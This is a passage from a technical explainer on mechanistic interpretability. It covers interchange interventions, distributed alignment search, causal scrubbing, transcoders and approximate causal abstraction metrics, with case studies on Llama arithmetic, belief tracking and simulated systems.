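Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried this on a three-layer network that had learned the equality task from examples, with random vectors as the symbols. In the first layer, DAS found directions for $E_1$ and $E_2$ with an IIA of 100%, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached only 60%. DAS did little better than chance in the second and third layers, so the network seems to make both comparisons in its first layer. These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same pairs that trained the rotation. As a check, the researchers ran DAS on untrained networks. It couldn't raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was far larger than the input.

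In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) credits a 2023 paper by Wu and colleagues with making DAS practical for large language models. DAS is now a common tool. For example, *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses it to test whether separate cues from numbers and units steer a model's comparisons.

### What a score of 100% shows

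An IIA of 100% shows that, for the variables tested, the network and the algorithm give the same output after swaps built from real inputs. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) makes a stronger claim than the score supports when it states that high IIA means "the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented".

The score compares outputs and doesn't check what the swapped activations contain, so it can be high even when they store the inputs to a variable rather than its value. Geiger, Wu and colleagues used DAS on a BERT model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found directions for the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100%. A second rotation then split those directions into one part for the identity of each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT apparently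 stored the two words at that point and computed their relation later. In the equality network, by contrast, the directions for $E_1$ didn't split into the separate symbols.

**The swapped values come from real inputs.** A swap can create a new combination, as with $h_1 = 0.45$ and $h_2 = 0.5$ above, but each part of it must occur on some input. The equality network differs from the algorithm when $h_3$ and $h_4$ are both 1, but no input produces that state, so the score is still 100%. Strictly, a perfect score over all pairs establishes only the relation that Lorenz and Tull call interchange abstraction. This is weaker than constructive abstraction, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues say such a score establishes.

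**The test covers only the variables researchers swapped.** Perfect scores for $E_1$ and $E_2$ come from swapping each one separately, so they don't show what happens when both change at once. The scores also cover only the sampled inputs, and researchers often include only inputs that the network answers correctly.

### Months, weekdays and ordinary addition

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weights language model, answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, so a natural guess was that the model would instead move six steps around a circle of twelve.

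The tests covered months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. The initial hypothesis had three variables: the starting point (August), the offset (six) and the result (February). If it is right, swapping the starting point from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make Llama answer December. Each task used a sample of 4,096 pairs of prompts that Llama had answered correctly, with 3,584 for training DAS and 512 for testing it. The search covered every layer at the last token, where the model produces its answer.

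The evidence suggested that layer 18 combines the starting point and the offset. The two were separable just before that layer's MLP (its main block of neurons), and the result appeared just after it.

| Task | IIA, starting point | IIA, offset | IIA, result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

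These scores show where the model combines its inputs but not how, because a model that moved around a circle of twelve months would also need a starting month, an offset and a result.

Swapping results between tasks distinguished ordinary addition from addition on a circle of twelve. When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer-18 result from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, Llama tended to output 14. Months questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although the answer to both is March. On a circle of twelve, they would have produced the same number. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a months prompt tended to produce February. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, swaps from addition worked at least 40% of the time. For months, they worked about as often as Llama answers such questions correctly without a swap. Feucht and colleagues also traced most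 of the addition to 28 neurons that all the tasks share, about 0.2% of the layer-18 MLP.

I find the evidence for an intermediate sum convincing, but the algorithm misses a good deal of Llama's behavior. As written, it always converts the sum to the right month. Llama got every months question right when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% right when it was larger. Those errors couldn't lower the DAS scores, because every pair came from correctly answered prompts. Even on months questions that Llama got wrong, 63% of swaps into addition revealed the correct sum. Many of the mistakes therefore seem to happen when Llama converts the sum to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues leave for future work.

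Swaps from months into addition raised the probability of 114 as well as that of the intended answer, 14, and sometimes made 114 the more likely of the two. The swaps succeeded just over 60% of the time if such answers count as successes. Weekdays fit the algorithm only if Monday is number 5 instead of number 1, and Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand why. In plain addition, the task the algorithm is named after, the scores for the two inputs were only 62% and 64%. Llama seems to have partly combined the two numbers before layer 18's MLP, whereas the algorithm keeps them separate until it adds them.

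### Tracking what characters believe

A well-chosen pair of inputs can distinguish between two explanations without a second task. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a different drink, and asked it what one character believes a container holds. In the proposed algorithm, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in the story. To answer, it uses the labels of the character and the container to find the label of the right drink, then uses that label to look up the drink's name.

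In one experiment, the answer to the base story was coffee, the second drink mentioned. The source story reversed the order of the characters and containers and used new drinks. Its answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues replaced the last token's activations in the base run with those from the source run, one layer at a time. After layer 56, Llama answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activations held the answer itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer", which was the first drink in the base story and the answer to neither question. The activations in those layers must have carried something like "the first drink", which Llama then looked up in the base story.

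Similar swaps located the earlier steps. The labels of characters and containers were at their own words in layers 20 to 34 and at the drinks in layers 33 to 38. When a story also said that one character could see the other, Llama performed a further lookup. Prakash and colleagues couldn't determine exactly what it retrieves, because their stories had only two characters. They used 80 correctly answered cases per experiment, so their algorithm describes how Llama succeeds on these simple stories, not how it fails.

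### When the list gets longer

Two characters occupy only two positions. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether lookup by position still works for longer lists, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" extended to 20 groups, in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Position determined the answer near the start and end of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behavior. The other answers it influenced tended to come from nearby groups, which suggests that the model's positional information was only approximate.

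They proposed two more mechanisms. A lexical mechanism finds the group containing the word in the question, and a reflexive mechanism points directly to the answer word. To separate all three mechanisms, they built pairs of inputs for which each one predicts a different answer after the same swap. They then combined the three in one high-level model and learned the weight of each from swaps.

This study compared full probability distributions over the possible answers instead of single outputs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the combined model averaged 0.95 and the position-only model 0.44. Treating every group as equally likely scored 0.50, better than the position-only model's confident guesses. The combined model's weights don't hold for all text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues put long stretches of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism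 weakened and the positional one became less precise.

Failed swaps can also show how to improve an algorithm. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) sort inputs into groups whose members can exchange activations without causing a disagreement between the algorithm and the network. For the position-only account of Gemma, with lists of ten, this method automatically separated the first three positions and the last one from the six in between.

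Li and colleagues also tried the procedure on a small GPT-2 model that had learned to compute "(A and B) or C". DAS found a site that seemed to hold the final answer, but with an IIA of only about 78%. Swaps agreed mostly on inputs where "A and B" was false. The final answer equals C on those inputs, so swaps would also agree there if the site held only C. Li and colleagues added "A and B" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which split that variable into A and B. The result matched the formula as written, not the logically equivalent "(A or C) and (B or C)".

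## What do related interpretability methods preserve?

Interchange interventions are one of many ways to test an explanation of a network. Geiger and colleagues show that many other methods amount to testing a small high-level model, often with only two or three variables. Writing down that model makes a method's limits easy to see, because the method can test only what the model has variables for.

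### Matching outputs

The smallest of these models has a single arrow, from input to output. LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, fits a simple model such as a decision tree to a network's behavior near one input x. Its score is the average distance between the two models' outputs:

$$\frac{1}{|\Delta_x|}\sum_{x'\in\Delta_x}\text{Distance}\big(\mathcal{L}(x'),\,\mathcal{H}(x')\big)$$

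Here $\Delta_x$ is a set of inputs close to x, and a score of 0 is a perfect match. LIME changes the input but not the network, and only the outputs of the explanation and the network have to agree. It therefore gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, whatever happens inside them. On inputs of 0s and 1s, the correct explanation of the equality network and the explanation that compares a with c would get the same score.

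The cause can also be outside the network. CEBaB, a benchmark of restaurant reviews, is used to study how food quality affects the star rating that a model predicts from a review. Geiger and colleagues drop every other variable, including the review's text, which leaves a causal model in which food quality causes the predicted rating.

### Probing

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some concept, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. The probe's predictions have to match the correct labels, but this places no requirement on the network's own behavior. Probing belongs to the association level of Pearl's ladder because the network runs unaltered.

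In the equality network, a probe could perfectly predict which of a and b is larger from $h_1$ and $h_2$. But the next layer uses only the sums $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_3 + h_4$, so changing $h_1$ and $h_2$ from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 flips the probe's prediction without changing the network's output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that probing studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

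A probe can score well on units that mainly respond to something else. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) probed for 1,500 two-word phrases. Probes using a single neuron averaged 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the text that activated each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the phrase.

### Patching activations and paths

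Activation patching usually means the same thing as an interchange intervention. Researchers often use it for mediation analysis, which asks how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen group of units Z. Suppose the input changes from x to x′, and write Y for the network's output:

$$\text{Total effect} = Y(x') - Y(x)$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = Y(x') - Y\big(x' \text{ with } Z \text{ held at its value on } x\big)$$

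If the two are equal, holding Z at its old value undoes the whole change. Geiger and colleagues prove that this holds when the network abstracts to a three-variable chain in which the input affects the output only through Z.

In the equality network, changing the input from 1, 1, 0, 1 to 1, 0, 0, 1 lowers y from 0.01 to 0. If we run the new input but hold $h_1$ and $h_2$ at their old values of 0, y stays at 0.01, so the entire effect of −0.01 passes through these two units.

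This locates the effect but doesn't show what the units represent, because Z in the chain is just a list of activations. All four h units together would pass the test for every change of input, since nothing in this network bypasses them. Testing what they represent requires an algorithm that predicts the output after each swap. Interchange intervention accuracy measures how often those predictions match the network's output.

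Path patching tests the connections between units. Researchers choose sender units, receiver units, and often other units to freeze. They compute the values the receivers would have if the senders took their values from the source input and the frozen units kept their values from the base input. Then they run the network on the base input, replacing only the receivers' values with the computed ones.

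In one example, the base is 1, 1, 0, 1, the source is 1, 0, 1, 1, and the senders are $h_1$ and $h_2$. With $k_2$ as the only receiver, its value drops from 1 to 0 and the answer changes from no to yes. With $k_3$ as the only receiver, its value rises from 0 to 1 and the answer changes as well. With $k_1$ as the only receiver, nothing changes. The route through $k_2$ and the route through $k_3$ are therefore each enough to change this answer, which the algorithm can't represent because the k units are unmapped.

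### Removing parts of a network

An ablation overwrites some of a network's activations to see what the network does without the information they carry. The input stays fixed, and the replacement values can be zeros, averages, values with added noise, or activations from another input. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a three-variable collider, a model in which the input and a switch both have arrows to the output. The switch is 1 when the ablation is in place and 0 otherwise. The output must be the network's normal output when the switch is 0, and what the researchers predicted for the damaged network when it is 1. For example, if they tried to erase the concept "dog", the network should caption pictures of dogs badly and other pictures as before. The model has a variable for whether the concept is gone but none for the concept itself, so an ablation can test whether a network uses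 a concept but not how it does so.

The result can also depend on the replacement value. If you set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to 0 in the equality network, it behaves as if a always equaled b. If you set both to their average over the sixteen inputs, 0.25, it behaves as if a never equaled b. On the input 1, 1, 0, 1, replacing them with 0 doesn't change the answer, but replacing them with their averages does. Someone who tried only zeros on that input would wrongly conclude that the two units don't matter.

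In circuit analysis, researchers propose a small set of the network's parts, called the circuit, and ablate everything else. The circuit has to preserve one chosen behavior, but the network's other behaviors can change.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this with a small language model trained on children's stories, in which only eight neurons per layer can be active at once. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98. They used two scores:

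$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}$$

$P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability when every neuron outside the circuit is set to 0, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability when the circuit's own neurons are set to 0. Ideally F is 1 and C is 0. A circuit of 11 neurons reached F = 0.95 and C = 0.2. Those neurons alone give "eat" a probability of about 0.93, but the network without them still gives it about 0.20, so something outside the circuit also contributes to the prediction. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached an F of at least 0.95.

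Both scores concern the probability of one word after one prompt. F can exceed 1, because some of the ablated neurons may have been suppressing the word. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* adds formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the behavior, whether the behavior is localized in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. It applies these tests to six published circuits.

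### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a more demanding kind of ablation. An explanation of a network implies that many activations are interchangeable, and causal scrubbing swaps as many of them as the explanation allows, all in the same run.

In one of its examples, a network reads three numbers. Under the proposed explanation, unit A records whether the first number is greater than 3, unit B records the same for the second number, and unit D records whether either is. Unit C and the third number don't matter. The inputs 5, 6, 7 and 8, 0, 4 both start with a number greater than 3, so A's activation on one should work equally well on the other. The procedure goes as follows:

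1. Pick an input and start from the network's output.
2. For each unit that the explanation treats as important, pick a random input that gives the corresponding high-level variable the same value.
3. Build the unit's activation from that input, repeating the procedure for everything the unit depends on.
4. Give the units that supposedly don't matter their activations on random inputs.
5. Repeat this many times and compare the network's average performance with its normal average.

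Redwood Research prefers random activations to zeros and averages because random activations keep a unit's usual range of values while removing any connection to the current input. Zeros and averages can put the network in states it never normally reaches, as the average of 0.25 did above.

The test compares averages, so its result depends on what you average. Suppose your explanation of the equality network is that none of its hidden units matter. Scrubbing then replaces all of their activations with those from a random input. The network still answers yes half the time, so the explanation passes if you measure how often it answers yes. If you measure accuracy, it drops from 100% to 50% and the explanation fails.

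*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 et al., 2023) tested causal scrubbing on artificial graphs where the right answer was known. The method identified true explanations and could measure how wrong others were, but it also had limitations.

### An explanation that passes one test and fails the other

In another wrong explanation of the equality network, $h_1$ and $h_2$ together store all four symbols, and so do $h_3$ and $h_4$. The last step reads c and d from $h_1$ and $h_2$, and a and b from $h_3$ and $h_4$, then checks whether both pairs of symbols match or neither does. This explanation gives the right answer on every input, but it reverses the roles of the two groups of units.

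Causal scrubbing can replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ only with activations from an input that has the same four symbols. Only the original input has them, so nothing in the network changes and the explanation gets a perfect score.

An interchange intervention reveals the mistake. Let the base be 0, 0, 0, 0 and the source 0, 0, 0, 1, and replace the base's values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ with the source's. Both units are 0 in both runs, so the network still outputs yes. In the algorithm, the first copy now comes from the source, where c and d differ. Since a and b still match, the algorithm outputs no. Over all 512 swaps, the IIA is only 50%.

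Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions give different results because causal scrubbing never intervenes on the algorithm. It makes only changes that should have no effect if the explanation is correct, so adding detail to a variable leaves fewer changes to test. Interchange interventions also make changes that should have an effect, and check whether the predicted effect occurs. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

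Causal scrubbing is stricter in other respects. It randomizes the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, whereas an interchange intervention lets them recompute as usual. It also changes many parts at once, whereas researchers often use interchange interventions to swap one variable at a time.

### Replacement models

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also analyze other units, called features. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder uses such features to predict the output of a layer's MLP from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) applied transcoders to language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders. Anthropic (2025)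 describes first identifying features and then working out the circuits through which they interact.

A replacement model is a network whose MLPs have been replaced with transcoders. Each transcoder is trained to match its MLP's output on sampled text while the original weights stay fixed. Researchers often check whether the replacement model predicts the same next tokens as the original. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports a match on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and concludes that the quality of the replacement can't explain why a certain kind of circuit was missing. Matching predictions don't support that conclusion, because a replacement can produce the same outputs by a different mechanism.

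Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, built a simple example. The original network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, using ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for each number separately. A transcoder trained on random lists learns almost exactly these features. Olah then made 5% of the training data one repeated list, p, which has 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature of this form:

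$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p\cdot x - b)$$

It detects p and outputs p. The usual features for the first three numbers also shifted so that they no longer responded to p. Training penalizes a transcoder for having many active features, so handling p with one feature instead of three reduces the penalty. The original network doesn't treat p specially.

For example, suppose λ = 1, b = 2, and no other feature is active near p. On p, the feature's strength is 3 − 2 = 1, so the transcoder's first three outputs are 1, 1, 1, matching the network's. If the first input drops to 0.9, the network returns 0.9, 1, 1, but the transcoder returns 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, because each of its three outputs depends on all three inputs. In the network, each output depends only on its own input.

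The Jacobian of a layer, a table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input, shows this directly. For the first three numbers at p, the two Jacobians are:

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the Jacobians. Computing them in full would take a great deal of computation, but comparing their effects on random vectors takes little and gives the same penalty on average. With this penalty, the memorized feature disappeared, although some other features remained slightly wrong. Olah presents these results as very preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect Jacobian match to be the right target for real models, where several features share the same neurons.

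The mismatch appears in real models too. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians in Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. One transcoder scored about 0.3. Almost all of that came from features that nearly copied a single neuron, and the remaining features alone scored about 0.05. They also ablated the contributions of the transcoder features that matched the 28 neurons Feucht and colleagues linked to addition in Llama. This cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects. However, Jacobians describe only small changes, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test faithfulness under larger interventions.

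In Korznikov and colleagues' model, each MLP's output is a sum of contributions from eight active neurons, so they could compare learned features with known ones. They gave a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average cosine similarity to the neurons' true output vectors was 0.709 for the transcoder's features and 0.465 for the autoencoder's (1 is a perfect match). The transcoder still predicted the layer's output with a normalized error of only 0.01, so it could get the output nearly right without learning the correct features.

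Some replacement models use cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write directly to several later layers. These models can therefore skip a step that the original network performs. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the features that relied most on these long-range connections tended to be the least similar to real neurons, although they tested only two cross-layer transcoders.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that an explanation drawn from a replacement model holds for the original network only if the replacement is faithful. Researchers can reduce this dependence by changing a feature inside the original network. If the predicted effect appears in its output, they have evidence for the explanation that is partly independent of the replacement.

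The table lists which properties each method tests.

| Method | Input-output behavior | Responses to intervention | Counterfactuals in single cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Yes, near one input | Only changes to the input | Only changes to the input |
| Probing | No | No | No |
| Mediation analysis | No | Whether an effect passes through chosen units | Yes, for a chosen pair of inputs |
| Path patching | No | Whether an effect passes through chosen connections | Yes, for a chosen pair of inputs |
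| Circuit ablation | On a chosen task, with the other parts ablated | Only ablations | Only ablations, if scored prompt by prompt |
| Causal scrubbing | On average | Only swaps that should have no effect | No |
| Interchange interventions compared with an algorithm | Yes, when base and source are the same | Yes, for the variables swapped | Yes, for the variables swapped |
| Replacement model, outputs only | Yes, on sampled text | No | No |
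| Replacement model with Jacobian matching | Yes, on sampled text | Only small changes to a layer's input | Only small changes to a layer's input |

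## How much carries over when the match is only approximate?

Explanations of trained networks are almost never exact. In the months task, for example, Llama agreed with the addition algorithm on 85% to 98% of swaps, depending on the variable. An **approximate abstraction** is a pair of models that agree to a measured degree, and what you can infer from the smaller model depends on how you measure their agreement.

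### Three choices behind every score

Geiger and colleagues turned the exact definition into a graded one. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe it in terms of three choices: how to compare two results, how likely each intervention is, and how to summarize the comparisons. If d is a distance between two high-level states, the error for a single intervention i is

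$$e(i) = d\Big(\tau\big(\text{Solve}(\mathcal{L}_{i})\big),\ \text{Solve}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big)$$

The error for a single intervention is the distance between the two sides of the equation that defines an exact abstraction. Researchers draw interventions from a probability distribution and summarize the errors, usually by their mean or maximum.

Suppose the low-level model adds two whole numbers, and the alignment rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. The high-level model adds the rounded numbers. For 23 + 34, the low-level model gives 57, which rounds to 50, and the high-level model gives 20 + 30 = 50. For 27 + 35, the low-level model gives 62, which rounds to 60, but the high-level model still gives 50. It loses the carry, so it is exactly 10 too low whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. That happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. If all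 pairs are equally likely, the same two models get these scores:

| Distance between answers | Summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 if they are equal, 1 if not | Mean | 0.45 |
| Size of the difference | Mean | 4.5 |
| Size of the difference | Worst case | 10 |

How often the models agree depends just as much on the input distribution. They always agree if every last digit is 4 or less, and never agree if every last digit is 5 or more.

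Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1 minus the mean error when the distance between outputs is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and all pairs of inputs are equally likely. The small network that computes "p and q" had an IIA of 81%, but its IIA would be 25% if you tested only the eight swaps for which the algorithm returns true.

### The worst case and the average

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) call a high-level model an α-approximate abstraction if its worst-case error, over all inputs and allowed interventions, is at most α. When α is 0, the model is an exact τ-abstraction.

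A worst-case bound of α applies to every individual case. If rounded addition gives 50, the correct rounded answer must be 50 or 60. The claim "the answer is below 70" therefore always carries over to the low-level model, but "the answer is below 60" may not. A claim about a result carries over if it would stay true after the result moved by up to α.

A mean error limits how common large errors can be, but it guarantees nothing about a single case. If the mean is 4.5, errors of 10 or more can occur in at most 45% of cases, because a larger share would raise the mean above 4.5. This limit holds only for the distribution over which the mean was computed.

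Worst-case error also has drawbacks. With yes-or-no outputs, one failed swap puts it at its maximum, so a nearly perfect explanation can score the same as a useless one. The worst case may also be something nobody would do, such as Beckers and colleagues' example of setting a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. They therefore also define an error that averages over inputs and over the likely ways of carrying out a high-level intervention, but still takes the worst high-level intervention. They also measure the probability that the error reaches some threshold β, which suits people who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

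Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance, including giving no weight to variables whose values don't matter to them. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object that the researcher must then decide how important the high-level variables are when they have only just invented them. They add that if you already know what the model is for, you can test it on that task directly. The objection is weaker for a network's outputs, which exist before anyone proposes an explanation, than for the intermediate variables.

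### Errors along a chain of simplifications

If you simplify a network in two stages with errors e and e′, you want the total error to be at most e + e′. Otherwise, you would have to check every new simplification against the original network. Rischel and Weichwald argue that any measure of abstraction error should have this property, and prove that theirs does.

Under some popular measures, the error of two successive simplifications can exceed the sum of their separate errors. In one of Rischel and Weichwald's examples, two air conditioners affect the temperature of a room. The first simplification removes the influence of the second air conditioner, and the next removes the influence of the first. Error is measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With both air conditioners at their top setting, the two steps have errors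 of 0.22 and 0.39, which add up to 0.61, but the final model's error relative to the original is 1.52. The original predicts a temperature above 1 in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in about 1%. (Rischel and Weichwald print 0.01%, but their formulas give a probability of about 0.01.) In other examples, the gap can be arbitrarily large. Under Rischel and Weichwald's own measure, the two steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the final model's error is 0.37, which is less than their sum of 0.42.

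Errors can also grow when the scale changes between stages. Beckers and colleagues show that abstracting a model after approximating it can multiply the original error. Suppose you round the answers in the addition example again, this time down to a multiple of a hundred. For 55 + 45, the correct answer is 100 and rounded addition gives 90, an error of 10. After the second rounding, the answers are 100 and 0, so the error is 100.

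### Ten systems with known explanations

To find out which measures can tell right explanations from wrong ones, you need systems whose correct explanation you already know. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, built ten:

- a gas of 128 particles, explained by the ideal gas law or a refinement of it
- individual predators and prey, explained by equations for the two populations
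- diffusing particles, explained by the heat equation in one dimension
- a vibrating lattice, explained by the heat equation in two dimensions
- a simulated magnet, explained by a simpler standard model of magnetism
- a transformer compiled from a short program that ranks numbers, explained by that program
- a network of genes, explained by a rule that one signal switches on a gene in neighboring cells
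- the wires of a circuit that adds two-bit numbers, explained by arithmetic on whole numbers
- the voltages in a smaller adding circuit, explained by logic gates
- the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, described as transistors, as gates and as instructions

Méloux and colleagues also made incorrect versions of each pair. They replaced one logical operation with another in the adding circuits, compressed the gas until the ideal gas law failed, and fixed one bit of the processor at 0.

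They then tried over thirty measures. Some compare outputs, how outputs respond to input changes, or the information in internal states, and others intervene on internal variables. On a scale from 0 to 1, a measure had to give correct explanations an error of at most 0.10 and incorrect ones at least 0.15. Many measures could be computed for only a few of the systems, and several others, including some based on information, gave correct explanations a high error. Measures based on causal abstraction worked on every system and best separated correct explanations from incorrect ones. However, only one of the ten systems is a neural network, and it was not trained, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about trained networks.

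### Six wrong explanations that give the right outputs

Méloux and colleagues also designed six explanations that are wrong internally but match the low-level model's outputs in ordinary runs.

| Case | Low-level model | Wrong explanation | Does IIA detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hidden cause | An unmapped resource r multiplies the final number of prey by 1 + γr | Only the starting populations matter | No |
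| 2. Backup path | y = m or (a xor b), with a and b unmapped | y = m | No |
| 3. Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | m = 3x, z = ⅔m + 3 | No |
| 4. False link | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Yes |
| 5. Unreached state | m is always 0 or 2, and the output is 1 if m is at least 2 | The output is 1 if m is at least 1 | Yes |
| 6. Missing link | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | No |

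IIA misses cases 1 and 2 because its swaps never change the unmapped variables. It misses case 3 because the two mistakes in the explanation cancel out. If you take m from a run with x = 1 and insert it into a run with x = 0, m is 2 in the low-level model and 3 in the explanation, but z is 5 in both.

The results for cases 5 and 6 are puzzling. The same swap in case 6 gives y = 5 in the low-level model and y = 2 in the explanation, so IIA as usually defined should detect the error. It should miss the error in case 5, because no input makes m equal to 1. Both results probably depend on how Méloux and colleagues implemented the test, so case 6 is poor evidence against IIA in general.

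Their own measure, the **Causal Abstraction Error** (CAE), detects all six. It is the average of the error e(i) over trials that go like this:

1. Choose at random how many high-level variables to set, which ones, and to what values.
2. Choose a low-level state that the alignment translates into those values.
3. On some trials, also overwrite the unmapped variables with random values.
4. Run both models and measure the distance between their results.

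CAE sets variables to chosen values instead of copying them from other runs, so it can reach states that no input produces. It also detects case 3, because it gives m the same value in both models. If m is 3, z is 6 in the low-level model and 5 in the explanation. Another version of CAE draws low-level interventions first and translates them into high-level ones, and also detects all six.

CAE also gives sensible intermediate scores. For the gas at low density, the ideal gas law had an error of 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the quantity predicted. The error rose steadily with density, to about 1 when the particles were closely packed. Making pressure proportional to the square root of temperature, rather than to temperature, raised the error to about 0.7. Méloux and colleagues say the refined gas law was slightly more faithful in most conditions, but at low density their figures show this for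 only one of the three quantities. Each score comes from ten samples, so such small differences don't mean much.

### Why unmapped variables need their own test

Without step 3, CAE misses cases 1 and 2. In case 2, a and b are both 0 in ordinary runs, so y always equals m. If a trial sets a to 1 and leaves b and m at 0, y becomes 1, but the explanation still gives 0. With random values for a, b and m, a quarter of trials fail. An explanation that leaves out a and b implies that they don't affect y, and you can check this only by changing them.

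This test can also count against a correct explanation. The k units in the equality network are unmapped, but the comparisons affect the output only through them. Overwriting $k_1$ with a random value can therefore change the answer even though the algorithm correctly describes how the network handles its inputs. Méloux and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling such variables "internal" and leaving them alone, so Step 3 applies only to variables that supposedly have no influence. In a trained network, someone has to decide which unmapped variables are internal, and a mistake can hide what the test is meant to find. For example, if you labeled a and b as internal, CAE would miss the backup path again.

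The ten systems provide little evidence about this step because most of them have no unmapped variables to perturb. According to one appendix, the two-bit adding circuit and the gene network are exceptions, but according to another, the adding circuit has no unmapped variables either. Support for step 3 therefore comes mainly from cases 1 and 2, which Méloux and colleagues built to show the problem.

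### How many trials it takes to find a rare error

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough for CAE to tell an incorrect explanation from a correct one. These explanations fail often, and rare errors take longer to find. Suppose an explanation is wrong in a share p of cases. The probability of seeing no error in n independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be 0.05, so

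$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. An error in 1% of cases takes about 300 trials to find, and an error in 0.1% of cases takes about 3,000.

Méloux and colleagues checked this relationship with the transformer that ranks numbers. Their wrong explanation gives the first number the highest rank whenever it is the smallest, which happens with probability 1/ℓ in a random list of ℓ different numbers. For lists of 2 to 15 numbers, the number of trials needed grew in proportion to ℓ, as expected. Longer lists also required larger transformers, but the number of trials depended on how rare the error was, not on how complex the network was.

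If n trials produce no errors, the formula still allows a true error rate of up to about 3/n. In one of the experiments on how Llama tracks beliefs, all 80 swaps gave the predicted answer, so the error rate on similar stories could still be almost 4%. The result covers only the kind of stories in the sample, so if some trigger never appears in them, no number of trials will reveal it.

### Finding the inputs where an explanation holds

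An IIA of 70% could mean that an explanation is exact for most inputs and useless for the rest, or that it is somewhat unreliable for all of them. Li and colleagues distinguish these possibilities by grouping inputs. They connect two inputs if swaps between them agree in both directions, then search for large groups with at least 98% of the possible connections.

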